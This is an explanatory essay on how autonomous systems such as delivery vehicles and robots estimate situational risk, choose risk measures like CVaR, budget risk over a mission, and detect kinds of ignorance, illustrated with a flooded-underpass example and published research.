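# Assessing risk and ignorance before acting: how autonomous systems can re-plan, and whether their self-assessment holds up against an adversary

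## The decision an autonomous system faces before it acts

An autonomous system is a machine or program that pursues goals in a changing environment with little or no human intervention. Examples include driverless vehicles, warehouse robots and software agents built on language models. Such a system acts on incomplete information because its sensors miss things, its map may be old, and people and other machines keep moving while it computes. Designers cannot work out every situation in advance, so they leave part of the judgement about danger to the system. This part is called *self-assessment*, the system's own estimate, made while running, of the risk of its next action and of how far it can trust that estimate. If the risk is too high or the estimate too unreliable, the system can drop the action and look for another plan.

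### A flooded underpass

A delivery vehicle on its usual route reaches an underpass where water covers the road. It cannot tell from its camera or map how deep the water is. If the water is shallow, the vehicle drives through and loses nothing. If it is deep, the vehicle stalls, and the recovery, repairs and missed deliveries cost the operator as much as 1,000 minutes of delay. A detour adds 10 minutes. The vehicle's software estimates a 0.5% probability that the water is deep.

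| Plan | Water is shallow | Water is deep |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 0 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
| Take the detour | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |

The case is imaginary and simpler than any real road. The water has only two depths, deep water always stalls the vehicle, and one unit covers both lateness and damage. The table leaves out the important detail of where the 0.5% came from. That figure might summarise thousands of wet-day crossings at this underpass, or it might be the output of an image classifier whose training pictures contained hardly any standing water. The table also lists only two plans, although a vehicle that has not yet entered the water could wait, measure the depth or call somebody.

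### From observation to action and back

Engineers usually describe an autonomous system's decision as one pass through a loop: observe, estimate the situation, plan, check the plan, act, and observe again. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (Sifakis, 2026) gives a general version, a "reference architecture" that describes the functions any agent (the unit that decides and acts) would need. Sifakis presents it as a theoretical model and does not prescribe a particular way to build it.

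To observe its surroundings, the vehicle's software turns raw camera and radar signals into a description of road, kerb and water, compares that description with what the system already has on record, and discards or flags whatever does not fit. The rest updates the *state*, the system's current record of everything that bears on what will happen next. Sifakis divides the state into two parts. The World covers the physical surroundings and the social ones, such as traffic rules and messages from other agents. The Self covers the hardware, the software and the agent's own knowledge. At the underpass, the water and the van that has just turned back belong to the World, while the battery charge, the age of the map and the mud on the camera lens belong to the Self. The mud makes the software's estimate of the water's depth less reliable.

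Some facts about the Self are easy to measure. In one of Sifakis's examples, a car whose battery falls below 15% generates the goal of recharging and selects a station. Missing knowledge is harder to detect because no sensor measures it. Sifakis describes a vehicle whose map is several years old. It can keep driving, but it has to recognize that the map is outdated and set itself the task of updating it. In situations the designers never foresaw, the agent must "recognize gaps in its knowledge and take action to fill them", which Sifakis calls the most challenging type of adaptation. He doubts that current machine learning supports it, because he thinks the necessary inference requires knowledge in a formal representation. One can agree that agents need this ability without accepting his explanation, since statistical methods also give signs of missing knowledge, though the quality of those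 signs varies widely.

A *plan*, in the simplest case, is a sequence of actions that should bring about a goal. A sequence is enough if only the agent changes the environment. Otherwise, Sifakis separates controllable actions, which the agent chooses, from uncontrollable ones, which the environment carries out regardless, such as a pedestrian stepping out or the water rising. A plan then needs branches, with a response ready for each thing the environment might do. The tree of possible futures grows exponentially with the number of steps, so planners can explore it only up to some horizon, and every plan leaves some futures unexamined. Partly for that reason, the agent executes only the first action of its chosen branch, updates the state and repeats the process. The vehicle might roll forward two metres and compare the waterline with the kerb. Changing the plan is easy while the wheels are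 on dry road but may be impossible halfway down the ramp, so a useful check must come before the vehicle reaches a point where it can't turn back.

*Anticipatory Thinking* (Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer, 2019) adds a check between planning and execution. The procedure searches a finished plan for conditions that many steps rely on but few steps establish. It then looks for events that would undo those conditions, and adds actions to the plan that would reduce the harm. In the paper's worked example, a robot crosses a grid to reach beacons in a strong wind. All eight moves of its plan depend on its being free to move, a condition that only the starting state supplies. A gust after any of the first four moves could carry the robot into a sandpit, and digging itself out takes three actions. Buying and packing a grappling hook adds two actions to the plan but cuts each escape to one action. If the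 robot falls into one pit, the total number of actions is the same with or without the hook, and if it falls more than once, the hook reduces the total.

This is a toy problem, and Amos-Binks and Dannenhauer leave most of the implementation to later work, but it exposes a weakness that is hard to design away. The procedure takes its list of harmful events from the agent's own model of what can happen. To score a revised plan, they propose multiplying the share of *identified* events that the added actions address by a term that compares the cost of those actions with the harm they avert. A danger missing from the model lowers neither factor, so a plan can pass the check with a good score and still fail when something happens that nobody had modelled.

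### Risk, knowledge and alternatives

The check in the loop combines three separate questions: how bad the outcome could be, how well founded that estimate is, and what else the system could do. For example, a vehicle may have the right probability for deep water but no indication that the figure is reliable. Or its software may correctly mark the figure as a guess when there is no other road to take.

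*Situational risk* is the spread of possible losses from a given plan in the present situation. An average over all underpasses in all weathers, calculated at the design stage, may be accurate but still be a poor guide to the risk at this one tonight. The emphasis on the present situation owes much to aviation. *Situational Awareness*, an overview from the engineers' professional association IEEE, traces the subject mainly to investigations of aircraft accidents and sets out the account that the human factors researcher Mica Endsley gave in a 1995 paper. In her account, a person must perceive the elements of a situation, comprehend what they mean and project what they will do next. Each of these can fail separately. A driver may see brown water but not notice that the kerb has vanished beneath it, or may judge the depth correctly but overlook that the water is still rising. Projection yields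 a range of possible losses, and comparing plans also requires a risk measure, which is a rule for turning that range into one number.

In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, the economist Frank Knight (1921) asks whether an estimate deserves any trust. He considers a manufacturer who must decide whether to enlarge his factory. The manufacturer estimates how the venture will turn out and separately judges what that estimate is worth. Knight argues that the manufacturer's confidence in the estimate affects what he does as much as the estimate itself. Knight used "risk" for cases in which calculation or past records give the distribution of outcomes over a group of similar instances. Champagne makers, for example, lose a steady proportion of their bottles to bursting and treat the loss as a cost of production. He used "uncertainty" for cases like the factory extension, which is too close to unique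 to belong to such a group. Engineers today use "risk" more loosely, for possible loss in either case, and divide missing knowledge into several kinds.

Knight himself raised the objection that someone facing one isolated choice has to act on some number, and a guessed 0.5% then leads to the same action as a well-founded one. The vehicle's software still has two reasons to assess how well founded its estimate is. First, the vehicle usually has other options, such as calling a dispatcher who holds the records of past floods. The call adds nothing if the 0.5% already summarises those records, but they might change a guess considerably. Second, the choice is seldom isolated. A fleet of vehicles with the same software repeats the same error at every flooded underpass, and these errors do not cancel out.

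Knight observed that people's confidence in their judgements is largely independent of what those judgements are worth, and software can have the same fault. He also noted that people rate their own and one another's judgement by how past predictions in some field turned out. Engineers can do this for software with logs, by counting how often the water proved deep when the software gave a 0.5% chance that it would. The agreement between the stated chance and the observed frequency is called *calibration*. Checking it for rare events takes many occasions. If the 0.5% were exactly right, two hundred such occasions would produce one deep flood on average, but would produce none more than a third of the time.

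Early mobile robots made the question of what else a system could do a technical one. In the robot system that Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) built at the Stanford Research Institute, a program named STRIPS produced the plan and another, PLANEX, executed it. *Some New Directions in Robot Problem Solving* (1972), by the same three researchers, describes the plans of those years as linear sequences of actions for one robot with one goal in a static environment. Their colleague Munson (1971), in *Robot Planning, Execution, and Monitoring in an Uncertain Environment*, distinguished the external world from the robot's internal model of it. He argued that because the model is bound to be incomplete, the robot must be able to monitor whether its plan is succeeding. PLANEX already did some of this. According to Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, it ran only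 the part of the plan that the task still needed and could rerun parts of it.

*Monitoring the Execution of Plans in SIPE* (Wilkins, 1984) combined monitoring with *re-planning*, which means replacing a plan's remaining steps when the situation, or the system's estimate of it, has changed. Its planner received new information as ready-made logical statements. For the delivery vehicle, most of the difficulty is getting from an image of brown water to the statement "the water is deep." The vehicle also cannot retry the underpass after stalling, the way a robot can retry a doorway it has missed. When a single failure is that serious, monitoring has to rely on forecasts, and their quality becomes the main concern.

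### When someone gains from the mistake

A setting is *adversarial* when someone who gains from the system's mistake chooses part of the situation, and that person is the *adversary*. The flooded underpass has not been adversarial so far, because rain caused the flooding and other drivers, though they have their own aims, gain nothing if the vehicle's software misjudges the depth. A gang that strips stranded vehicles for a living, however, might block the drain when a delivery is due, pull out the post that marks the depth, or tell the traffic service that the road is clear. Its members want *false reassurance*, the error of judging a dangerous situation safe. A rival courier firm might prefer *false alarms* and make a harmless puddle look deep, delaying its competitor by 10 minutes each time.

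An adversary adds a danger and also makes the 0.5% figure unreliable. The frequency from past crossings is a guide to the next one only if the unrecorded causes keep varying by chance. Knight observed that when the results of a game of chance show a bias, we assume that some definite cause is at work. The gang is such a cause, and it picked the evening because the vehicle was coming. Records of ordinary wet days therefore describe the wrong group of instances, however many the operator has collected.

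Sifakis's framework always treats the agent and its environment as players in a game, each with its own actions and goals, and he illustrates this with chess. Both chess players see the whole board, but at the underpass the opponent can change both what is there and what the vehicle's sensors detect. Sifakis lists malicious actions among the threats to an agent's internal operation, where the remedies are intrusion detection, access control and backups. These are necessary, but they don't stop the gang that blocks the drain, because it touches nothing inside the vehicle. The battery, software and camera all work, and the estimate is still wrong because the gang arranged the World to mislead the vehicle. Software agents can be misled in the same way through text, since the web pages and e-mails they read are part of their World and almost anyone can write one. An adversary who has learned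 how the software turns observations into probabilities can also arrange the scene to produce a low probability.

Can an autonomous system estimate the danger of its next action and the limits of its own knowledge well enough to change its plan when it should? Can it still do so when an opponent is trying to make those estimates wrong?

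## Situational risk: what is estimated and how it is measured

Crossing the flooded underpass causes a 1,000-minute delay with probability 0.5% and no delay otherwise, while the detour always adds 10 minutes. The situational risk of a plan is the probability distribution of the loss L given the system's present state and that plan, or P(L | state, plan). When another van turns back at the water's edge, the state changes and so does the distribution for crossing, even though the road and the vehicle are the same as before. We assume for now that the 0.5% is correct.

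### Risk in one situation

Before a machine enters service, engineers normally carry out a design-time hazard analysis, in which they list the harmful events they can foresee and rate how likely and how severe each one is. Gleirscher (2019), in *Risk Structures*, uses a car's airbag to show why one rating per event is too coarse. An airbag that goes off for no reason distracts a person at the wheel, but in autonomous mode only the shock of the bag matters. An airbag that fails to go off does no harm until there is a collision. Each additional function, hazard and driving situation requires more ratings. Engineers can make these ratings beforehand, but the machine has to re-assess some of them while it runs.

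A simpler approach is to assume the worst situation everywhere. Reich and Trapp (2020), in *SINADRA*, argue that such assumptions keep autonomous vehicles from using their full performance. For the delivery vehicle, this would mean never driving through standing water, which would add 10 minutes at every puddle.

Situational risk also differs from uncertainty in Knight's sense. Alnazer, Georgievski and Aiello (2022) apply his distinction to planning software in *Risk Awareness in HTN Planning*. They still call it risk when the probabilities are unknown at first, provided they can be obtained from statistics.

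The time-to-collision rule is a third thing that people confuse with situational risk. It divides the gap to an obstacle by the closing speed and triggers braking when the result is too small. The calculation includes neither probability nor severity. Wolf (2024), in *Ensuring Safe Autonomy*, describes two cases in which simple rules about distance and obstacles fail. In one, a car follows another at the gap required by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a widely adopted set of driving rules. The car in front swerves round a broken-down truck at the last moment, leaving the follower too close to the truck to stop. In the other, an off-road vehicle climbing a slope brakes for an obstacle, loses traction and starts to slide, and may roll over. Hitting the obstacle might have done less harm, but a braking threshold cannot compare the distributions of possible losses from braking and from hitting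 the obstacle.

Most methods for assessing risk on the road predict what other road users will do from their motion alone, according to Reich, Wellstein and colleagues (2021). Their method, SINADRA, adds knowledge about causes that precede a change in behaviour. It uses a Bayesian network, a graph in which each cause raises or lowers the probability of its effects. In Wolf's highway case, a traffic report about the truck could raise the estimated probability of a sudden swerve before any car had changed speed.

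### Assessing risk while the machine runs

*Dynamic risk assessment in autonomous vehicles motion planning* (Wardziński, 2008) proposes a control system that assesses the risk of current and foreseen situations and plans the vehicle's movement accordingly. Wardziński's *Safety assurance strategies for autonomous vehicles* (2008) contrasts this with the older strategy of identifying dangerous chains of events in advance and designing a barrier against each.

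Dynamic risk assessment has four steps. At the underpass, the software first identifies the hazard, water of unknown depth. It then estimates the likelihood of harm at 0.5% and the severity at 1,000 minutes. Next, it compares the result with a limit set by the operator. Finally, it passes the result to the planner, which can reject the plan or add a penalty to it.

The first step is the hardest to automate, because a robot in a kitchen or on a street encounters combinations that nobody listed. In *Action Planning for Autonomous Systems with respect to Safety Aspects*, Ertle, Gamrad and colleagues use general rules they call safety principles, such as that plastic close to intense heat is dangerous. A robot told to put a plastic bowl beside the sink might mistake the flat stovetop for a suitable place. The rule covers this case, even if no engineer anticipated it, because the robot's database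 lists the bowl as plastic and the stove as hot. A function attached to the rule then computes the risk as severity times probability.

Ertle and colleagues also wanted plans that keep some distance from danger, so they calculated the risk if the agent chose its next actions at random. If one of three permitted actions is fatal, the one-step risk is 33%. One move earlier, again with three permitted actions, the one-step risk is zero and the two-step risk is a third of a third, about 11%. For larger problems, they put the transition probabilities into a matrix M and multiply its nth power by the risk values of the situations. The planner then gives each move a weight of 1 plus the risk, in percentage points, of the situation it leads to, and a standard shortest-path algorithm finds the route with the lowest total weight.

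They tested this on an arcade game with acid pits. Looking two steps ahead, the planner found a nine-move route whose risk never exceeded 11.1%. Adding a moving monster and an emerald to collect raised the number of possible situations from 23 to 816. The route that fetched the emerald took 30 moves with a margin of one step and 42 with a margin of two, partly because the agent waited for the monster to reach the far corner. Its risk still peaked at 37.5%.

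These percentages describe an agent that acts at random. They measure how little room for error a route leaves, not the probability that the plan will fail. The cost formula also gives one percentage point of danger the same fixed weight as one move. The method assumes that every underlying process works without faults and that the robot's picture of its surroundings is complete. Ertle and colleagues admit that these conditions are not trivial. In *Safety of Autonomous Cognitive-oriented Robots*, Ertle (2013) reports further simulations and an experiment with a real robot, and concedes that the safety knowledge itself may be incomplete.

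A robot can also do harm without touching anyone. Voos and Ertle, in *Online Risk Assessment for Safe Autonomous Mobile Robots*, describe a robot that delivers medicine. It might run into the patient, which they call physical risk, or move slowly and gently but bring the wrong yellow box, which they call deliberative risk. The two need different responses because a fast reactive layer can slow the robot near a person, but only the planning layer can make it check the label on the box.

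Gleirscher's risk structures describe how several hazards fit together. Each *risk factor* divides the possible states into safe, risky and unlabelled ones. Events called endangerments lead into the risky region, and mitigations lead out of it. Slides from Gleirscher's July 2019 talk in Toulouse, also titled *Risk Structures*, apply this to city driving with six hazards, including a collision course, an inevitable collision and a fault in perception. Each hazard is either present or absent, which gives 64 combinations. Dependencies reduce the number to examine, because an inevitable collision causes an actual one, and a collision course requires an earlier rise in collision risk. The framework then orders many of the remaining states by danger without using probabilities, which is useful when nobody has good ones. Its weak point is the unlabelled region. Gleirscher works mainly with a permissive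 approach, in which analysts find dangerous states one after another and remove them from the safe set, so a vehicle is allowed to enter any dangerous state that no analyst has yet marked.

### From a spread of losses to one number

A planner needs a risk measure to compare plans with each other or with a limit. *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) begins with two extremes, which are judging a plan by its average outcome and judging it by its worst case. Few passengers would board a driverless car if they were assured only that it does not crash on average, while a car whose only aim was never to crash would never drive. The measures between these extremes give different results at the underpass.

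| Measure | Definition | Cross | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss | E[L], the sum of each loss times its probability | 5 | 10 |
| Value at risk (VaR) at 1% | the smallest z for which P(L > z) ≤ 1% | 0 | 10 |
| Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at 1% | the minimum over w of w + E[max(L − w, 0)] / 0.01 | 500 | 10 |
| Worst case | the largest possible loss | 1,000 | 10 |

CVaR at 1% is the average loss in the worst 1% of crossings. Half of those crossings involve deep water and a loss of 1,000 minutes, and the other half involve no loss, so the average is 500 minutes. The formula in the table gives the same figure with w = 0, since 5 / 0.01 = 500. Two common shortcuts give the wrong figure here because the loss is always either 0 or 1,000 minutes. Averaging all losses above the value at risk gives 1,000, and averaging all losses at or above it gives 5.

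A chance constraint has the form P(failure) ≤ δ, which a plan either satisfies or violates. If the failure is stalling, the crossing satisfies a limit of 1% but violates one of 0.1%. Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024) explain in *Risk-Aware Robotics* that chance constraints are closely related to value at risk, since the probability of a loss above a threshold is at most δ exactly when the value at risk at level δ does not exceed that threshold.

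So expected loss and the 1% constraint favour crossing, while CVaR and the 0.1% constraint favour the detour. All four calculations assume the same water and differ only in how much the operator minds a rare, large loss. Crossing has the lower expected loss as long as the probability of deep water is below 1%, but it has the lower CVaR at the 1% level only if that probability is below 0.01%. A chance constraint has a different weakness, because it ignores the size of the loss and would give the same result if a stall caused a million minutes of delay. Majumdar and Pavone therefore consider it suitable for yes-or-no events such as collisions, and unsuitable where the size of the loss varies.

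### What a risk measure should satisfy

Majumdar and Pavone ask which risk measures a sensible robot could use. They imagine an agency that requires a deposit before a robot may operate, large enough to satisfy the agency that the owner can cover the losses. Losses are measured in money, and ρ(L) is the deposit required for loss L. They then propose six axioms for ρ.

| Axiom | Requirement | Reason |
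|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | if L ≤ L′ in every outcome, then ρ(L) ≤ ρ(L′) | a plan that never costs more needs no larger deposit |
| Translation invariance | ρ(L + c) = ρ(L) + c | a certain charge, such as a toll, adds exactly its own amount |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(kL) = kρ(L) for k ≥ 0 | a change of currency only rescales the deposit |
| Subadditivity | ρ(L + L′) ≤ ρ(L) + ρ(L′) | one robot may make up for another's failure |
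| Comonotone additivity | ρ(L + L′) = ρ(L) + ρ(L′) if the two losses rise and fall together | robots that fail in the same conditions cannot cover for each other |
| Law invariance | equal distributions require equal deposits | it makes no difference which event brings the loss |

Expected loss, worst case and CVaR satisfy all six, but some popular measures do not. Many roboticists, for example, add the variance to the mean to penalise unpredictable plans, and Majumdar and Pavone show how this can go wrong. Suppose one controller has a cost of 1, 2, 3 or 4 with equal probability, and another has a cost of 2, 2, 3 or 4 in the same four outcomes. There is no reason to choose the second, since its cost is higher in one outcome and the same in the rest. But mean plus variance is 3.75 for the first and 3.4375 for the second, because raising the lowest cost reduces the variance by more than it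 raises the mean. A robot that minimises this measure would therefore choose the second controller.

Value at risk fails differently. In their other example, a robot chooses between a plan that costs 1, 2 or 3 and one that costs 1, 1.99 or ten billion, and in both the last outcome has a probability of 20%. Value at risk at the 30% level is 2 for the first plan and 1.99 for the second, so the robot accepts a 20% chance of a ten billion cost to save 0.01. The measure also violates subadditivity. In the underpass example, one crossing has a value at risk of 0 at the 1% level. If three vehicles cross three separate underpasses with independent depths, the chance of at least one stall is about 1.5%, and the value at risk of the total is 1,000 minutes, even though an operator who assessed each trip separately would have seen no risk.

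The axioms are open to dispute too. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt that subadditivity and comonotone additivity make sense for low-level control. Their example is a humanoid robot that receives one penalty when its torso leans and another when its gaze drifts. It can't perform the two tasks separately, so the sum of their deposits has no clear meaning. Positive homogeneity seems more doubtful still. Converting pounds into euros should not affect a decision, but losing a hundred vehicles instead of one is more than a change of units. An operator who can pay for one stall may go bankrupt after a hundred, so a prudent agency might want more than a hundred times the deposit.

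Expected utility theory can weight large losses more than proportionally. Alnazer and colleagues use it to look for the plan with the highest expected utility under a stated attitude to risk. Majumdar and Pavone warn that reshaping the cost function in this way can become "cost function hacking" and produce irrational behaviour if the designer is careless. The choice depends on which mistake an operator fears more. For a small operator whose survival is at stake, the argument from bankruptcy looks stronger than the argument from currencies.

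### Why a coherent measure is a worst case

Finance calls a measure *coherent* if it satisfies the first four axioms in the table. Every coherent measure has the form

ρ(L) = max E_Q[L], over all distributions Q in some fixed set.

It is the expected loss under the least favourable distribution in the set. One half of this result is easy to see. An expected loss under any single distribution satisfies all four axioms, with equality for sums. Taking the maximum over several distributions preserves the first three axioms but weakens the equality for sums to "at most", which is subadditivity, because the sum must be evaluated under a single distribution, whereas each loss alone can have its own worst one.

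The other half starts from a coherent measure. Subadditivity and positive homogeneity make it convex, and a convex function equals, at each point, the highest of the flat surfaces that touch its graph from below. Homogeneity makes these surfaces pass through zero, so each is a weighted sum of the losses in each outcome. Monotonicity rules out negative weights, and translation invariance makes the weights add up to one. The weights are therefore probabilities, so each surface is an expected loss, and the measure is the largest of these expected losses.

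For CVaR at level α, the set contains every distribution that multiplies the probability of each outcome by at most 1/α. At the 1% level the factor is 100, so the probability of deep water may rise from 0.5% to 50%, which makes the expected loss 500 minutes. Other sets give other measures. Akella and colleagues describe the entropic value at risk, whose set contains all distributions within a certain relative entropy of the original one. At the 1% level, this measure gives about 921 minutes for the crossing.

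CVaR can therefore also serve as a margin against a wrong estimate. An operator who suspects that the 0.5% might be too low by a factor of up to 100 can cover that error by applying CVaR at 1%. But in the theorem as Akella and colleagues state it, an outcome with zero probability in the original distribution also has zero probability in every other distribution in the set. If the software's model leaves out the possibility of a collapsed road under the water, CVaR will not account for it at any level.

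### Many crossings, one mission

If a vehicle makes 200 crossings, each with an independent 0.5% chance of deep water, the probability that it stalls at least once is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Every crossing satisfies the 1% limit, but a limit on each action does not by itself limit the risk over a whole mission.

Whether this matters depends on the operator's aim. If the operator only wants to minimize total time and the vehicle returns to service after each recovery, crossing is still faster, because 200 crossings take 1,000 minutes on average and 200 detours take 2,000. If a single stall would end the delivery contract, the operator needs a limit on the risk of a stall over the whole series.

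*Risk allocation* divides a mission's risk limit, Δ, among its steps. The probability that at least one step fails is never more than the sum of the steps' failure probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent. A planner can therefore keep the mission within Δ by giving each step i a limit δᵢ, provided that these limits add up to no more than Δ. Dividing Δ equally is simple but can rule out plans that meet the mission limit. For example, a delivery round might have a limit of 1% and four risky steps, of which the underpass carries a 0.5% risk and the others 0.1% each. Equal limits of 0.25% would rule out the underpass, even though the four risks add up to only 0.8%.

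A better planner chooses the route and the shares together, and uses the risk budget where it saves the most time per percentage point. Suppose an unlit shortcut elsewhere on the round would save 30 minutes and add 0.4 percentage points of risk, and the budget can't cover both the shortcut and the underpass. The shortcut saves 75 minutes per percentage point and the underpass saves 20, so the vehicle should take the shortcut and drive round the water.

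The sum is an upper bound and can be far too high. For 200 independent crossings it gives 100%, while the true figure is 63%. If all the crossings take place within an hour and the depth stays constant, the water is too deep for all of them or for none, and the probability of any stall stays at 0.5%. Frequent re-planning causes the opposite error if the planner allows a new 1% risk for each plan, because nothing then limits the risk of the whole mission. The planner has to deduct the risk it has already run.

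CVaR can give conflicting answers when the same decision is assessed at different times. Suppose a dispatcher accepts a delivery if the average delay in the worst two-thirds of cases is at most 10 minutes. By noon it will be clear which of two equally likely situations the vehicle is in. In one, the delay is exactly 10 minutes. In the other, it is 20 minutes with probability one-third and otherwise zero, so the worst two-thirds of cases also average 10 minutes. The delivery would therefore be acceptable at noon in either situation. But in the morning, the worst two-thirds of all cases average 12.5 minutes, so the dispatcher refuses it. Majumdar and Pavone give an example with the same structure and call the missing property *time consistency*.

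They address this by applying the measure one step at a time, working backwards from the last step, so that each assessment contains the later ones. They concede that the resulting number is hard to interpret, because it is a tail average of tail averages. It is also hard to compute accurately. Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, point out that the error bound for such nested measures grows by a factor of 1/α with every step, so at the 1% level three steps multiply it by a million.

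Pariente and Indelman study planning when the true state is unknown and the planner uses a *belief*, a probability distribution over possible states. They apply CVaR only to the immediate cost of each step, taken over the current belief, and add up the results as an ordinary planner would, rather than nesting CVaR. At the underpass, the crossing would enter the sum as 500 instead of 5. An existing planner needs only a new cost calculation, and the factor 1/α enters the error bound once. However, the total no longer describes the tail of the whole mission, so an operator who needs a mission limit still has to add one.

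### Tests of risk-aware planners

Outside textbook cases, planners estimate these measures from simulated futures. *RCSP* (2026), a method for robots among moving obstacles, scores each command by its average reward minus a multiple of its CVaR, the average risk in the worst share of simulations. The paper uses CVaR because a score based on the single worst simulation could make the robot brake, hesitate or take a long detour over one freak result when nearly all plausible futures were safe. Averaging the risk over all simulations would hide the few dangerous ones.

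The number of simulations matters as much as the choice of measure. With 100 simulated crossings, the worst 1% is a single crossing, so the estimated CVaR is either 0 or 1,000, never the true value of 500. There is a 61% chance that none of the 100 crossings contains deep water and the estimate is 0. With 10,000 simulations, the worst 1% contains 100 crossings, about half of them deep, and the estimate is usually near 500. A vehicle that must decide in a fraction of a second may not have time to run that many.

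Recent experiments suggest that accounting for the tail can reduce collisions. In *DiffCVaR* (2026), a robot crosses a moving crowd. A learned policy proposes a movement, a risk level and a safety margin, and a separate layer adjusts the movement until it meets a CVaR condition. Without that layer, the robot collided in 19.6% of runs. Among 30 obstacles, a denser crowd than those in training, the full method succeeded 2.08 times as often as plain reinforcement learning, in which the robot learns by trial and error. The two methods differ in several ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from using CVaR instead of an average. The ratio also does not give either method's success rate.

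*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) makes a more direct comparison of CVaR with expected cost and with no constraint, using a small wheeled TurtleBot3 robot. All the constrained methods use the same cost, which is 1 for each step in the danger zone or in collision and 0 otherwise. A near miss and a collision therefore have the same cost per step, and CVaR measures how much time the robot spends in danger on its worst runs. This comparison can't show the benefit that CVaR has over a chance constraint at the underpass, where the right choice depends on the size of the loss.

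Caution can also stop a robot from doing its job. In an example from Akella and colleagues, a rescue robot that plans for the worst case may find no acceptable path through the rubble, although any delay could harm the victim. A delivery vehicle with an easy detour can be much more cautious.

Some designers try to avoid such paralysis by varying how cautious the robot is. *Safe Navigation in Uncertain Crowded Environments Using Risk Adaptive CVaR Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a controller that recalculates its risk level as the robot moves and widens its margin when an obstacle approaches fast. DiffCVaR learns a similar adjustment. The robot becomes more efficient, but a limit based on the worst 1% of outcomes may be based on the worst 5% a moment later, so an operator can't combine these limits into a guarantee for the whole trip.

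### Where the probabilities come from

Voos and Ertle explain that they did not use measured probabilities because obtaining them would take an enormous number of experiments and statistical evaluations. Instead, they use rules that experts state in words. For example, the goal of delivering a drug counts as a large risk in itself, but the risk drops to small once the camera identifies the correct yellow box with high confidence. Such rules are easy to read and to correct, but nobody can compare "small" with an observed frequency until someone specifies which frequency it stands for.

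Newer methods use models to produce numerical risk estimates. SINADRA uses a network of causes, and DiffCVaR uses a mixture of bell curves that describes how the obstacles might move. Pariente and Indelman prove how close their planner's calculation comes to the answer that follows from the model of the robot and its sensors. RCSP's theoretical results are also conditional on its model. If a model gives deep water a probability of 0.5% and the true figure is 5%, these proofs remain valid, but the expected loss from crossing is 50 minutes instead of 5.

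Tests of risk-aware planners rarely check the probabilities. The usual results are success and collision rates, which measure the whole system's performance, so a robot with poor probability estimates can still score well if its safety margins are wide. To check directly, with 95% confidence, that the chance of a stall is below 0.5%, an operator needs about 600 independent crossings in comparable conditions without a stall. A limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000, and after a change to the drains the operator has to start counting again.

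## Ignorance: kinds of not knowing and ways to detect them

Few operators have logs of 600 crossings at one flooded underpass. More often, they have conflicting estimates of the risk: 0.5% from the delivery vehicle's image classifier, 0.1% from records of nearby roads, and 5% from a regional flood model. Nobody knows which figure to trust. *Ignorance* means not knowing enough to give the outcomes reliable probabilities, or not having thought of some outcomes at all. Engineers have several methods for detecting ignorance, and each detects some kinds but misses others.

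### Four kinds of not knowing

Even when the water depth is known, some vehicles get through and others stall because an oncoming lorry happens to push a wave into their air intake. This is *aleatoric uncertainty*, chance variation that more knowledge would not remove. With a thousand more records, the operator could estimate the stall frequency more precisely but still could not predict which vehicle will meet the lorry.

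*Epistemic uncertainty* comes from missing knowledge. The vehicle's uncertainty about tonight's depth is epistemic rather than due to chance, because the depth is fixed and reading a marked post at the roadside would remove the uncertainty.

A wrong model causes a different problem, because the error does not come from a shortage of data. Suppose the software calculates depth from the waterline on the kerb and assumes that the road is level, but the road under this bridge dips by 30 cm. More pictures of the kerb would only raise the software's confidence in a depth that is 30 cm too small.

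*Unawareness* means that the true outcome or cause is missing from the model. For example, water in an underpass may have washed away the road surface. If the software describes the underpass only by water depth, it will miss this danger even with a perfect depth reading.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or Epistemic? Does It Matter?*, argue that whether an uncertainty counts as chance or missing knowledge depends on what the engineer chooses to represent in the model. A vehicle that sees only the water has to treat the lorry's wave as chance, but it could predict the wave if it also had access to a traffic camera on the far side.

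A system can estimate aleatoric uncertainty from the spread of outcomes in its records. It can in principle detect epistemic uncertainty too, because a shortage of data leaves several models that fit the records equally well but disagree about the new case. It can detect that its model is wrong only when observations contradict the predictions, for example when water reaches the bumper at a calculated depth of 10 cm. By then the vehicle may be unable to turn back. Unawareness has no sign of its own, although a surprising observation can reveal that the model lacks something. If the road has collapsed under calm brown water, the vehicle observes nothing surprising until its wheels drop.

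### Disagreement among several models

An *ensemble* is a group of models that each make a separate prediction from the same input. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2017) train several neural networks on the same data from different random starting weights. For each new input, the software averages the networks' outputs and measures their spread. Where training data are plentiful, the networks learn to give similar answers. Where data are scarce, the starting weights have more influence, so the answers tend to diverge.

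Suppose that on one evening five networks each give a 0.5% probability of deep water, and on another evening four give 0.1% and the fifth gives 2.1%. The average is 0.5% on both evenings, so the expected loss from crossing is 5 minutes each time. But on the second evening, the expected loss based on the fifth network's estimate alone is 21 minutes, which is worse than the detour.

A common formula separates disagreement from chance. It uses entropy, H, a measure of how undecided a prediction is:

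disagreement = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction)

If every network gives deep water a probability of 50%, the average prediction has an entropy of one bit, and so does each network's prediction. The difference is zero, so all the uncertainty counts as chance. If half the networks give 0% and half give 100%, the average is still 50%, but each network is certain and its prediction has zero entropy, so the difference is one bit and all the uncertainty counts as disagreement between the networks.

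Ensembles miss errors that all their members share. Five networks trained on the same labels, which were all based on a level road, will predict the same wrong depth. They will also agree if none has an output for a collapsed surface.

Filos, Tigas, McAllister and colleagues (2020) tested ensembles on driving in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?* Each network scored how likely an expert driver would be to follow a proposed path. The planner rated each path by the lowest score any network gave it, then chose the path with the highest rating. The method treated large variation among the scores as a warning sign, and one version then asked a human driver for a demonstration and learned from it. The simulated tests included roundabouts and hills absent from the training data. The method detected and recovered from some of these changes, but not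 all.

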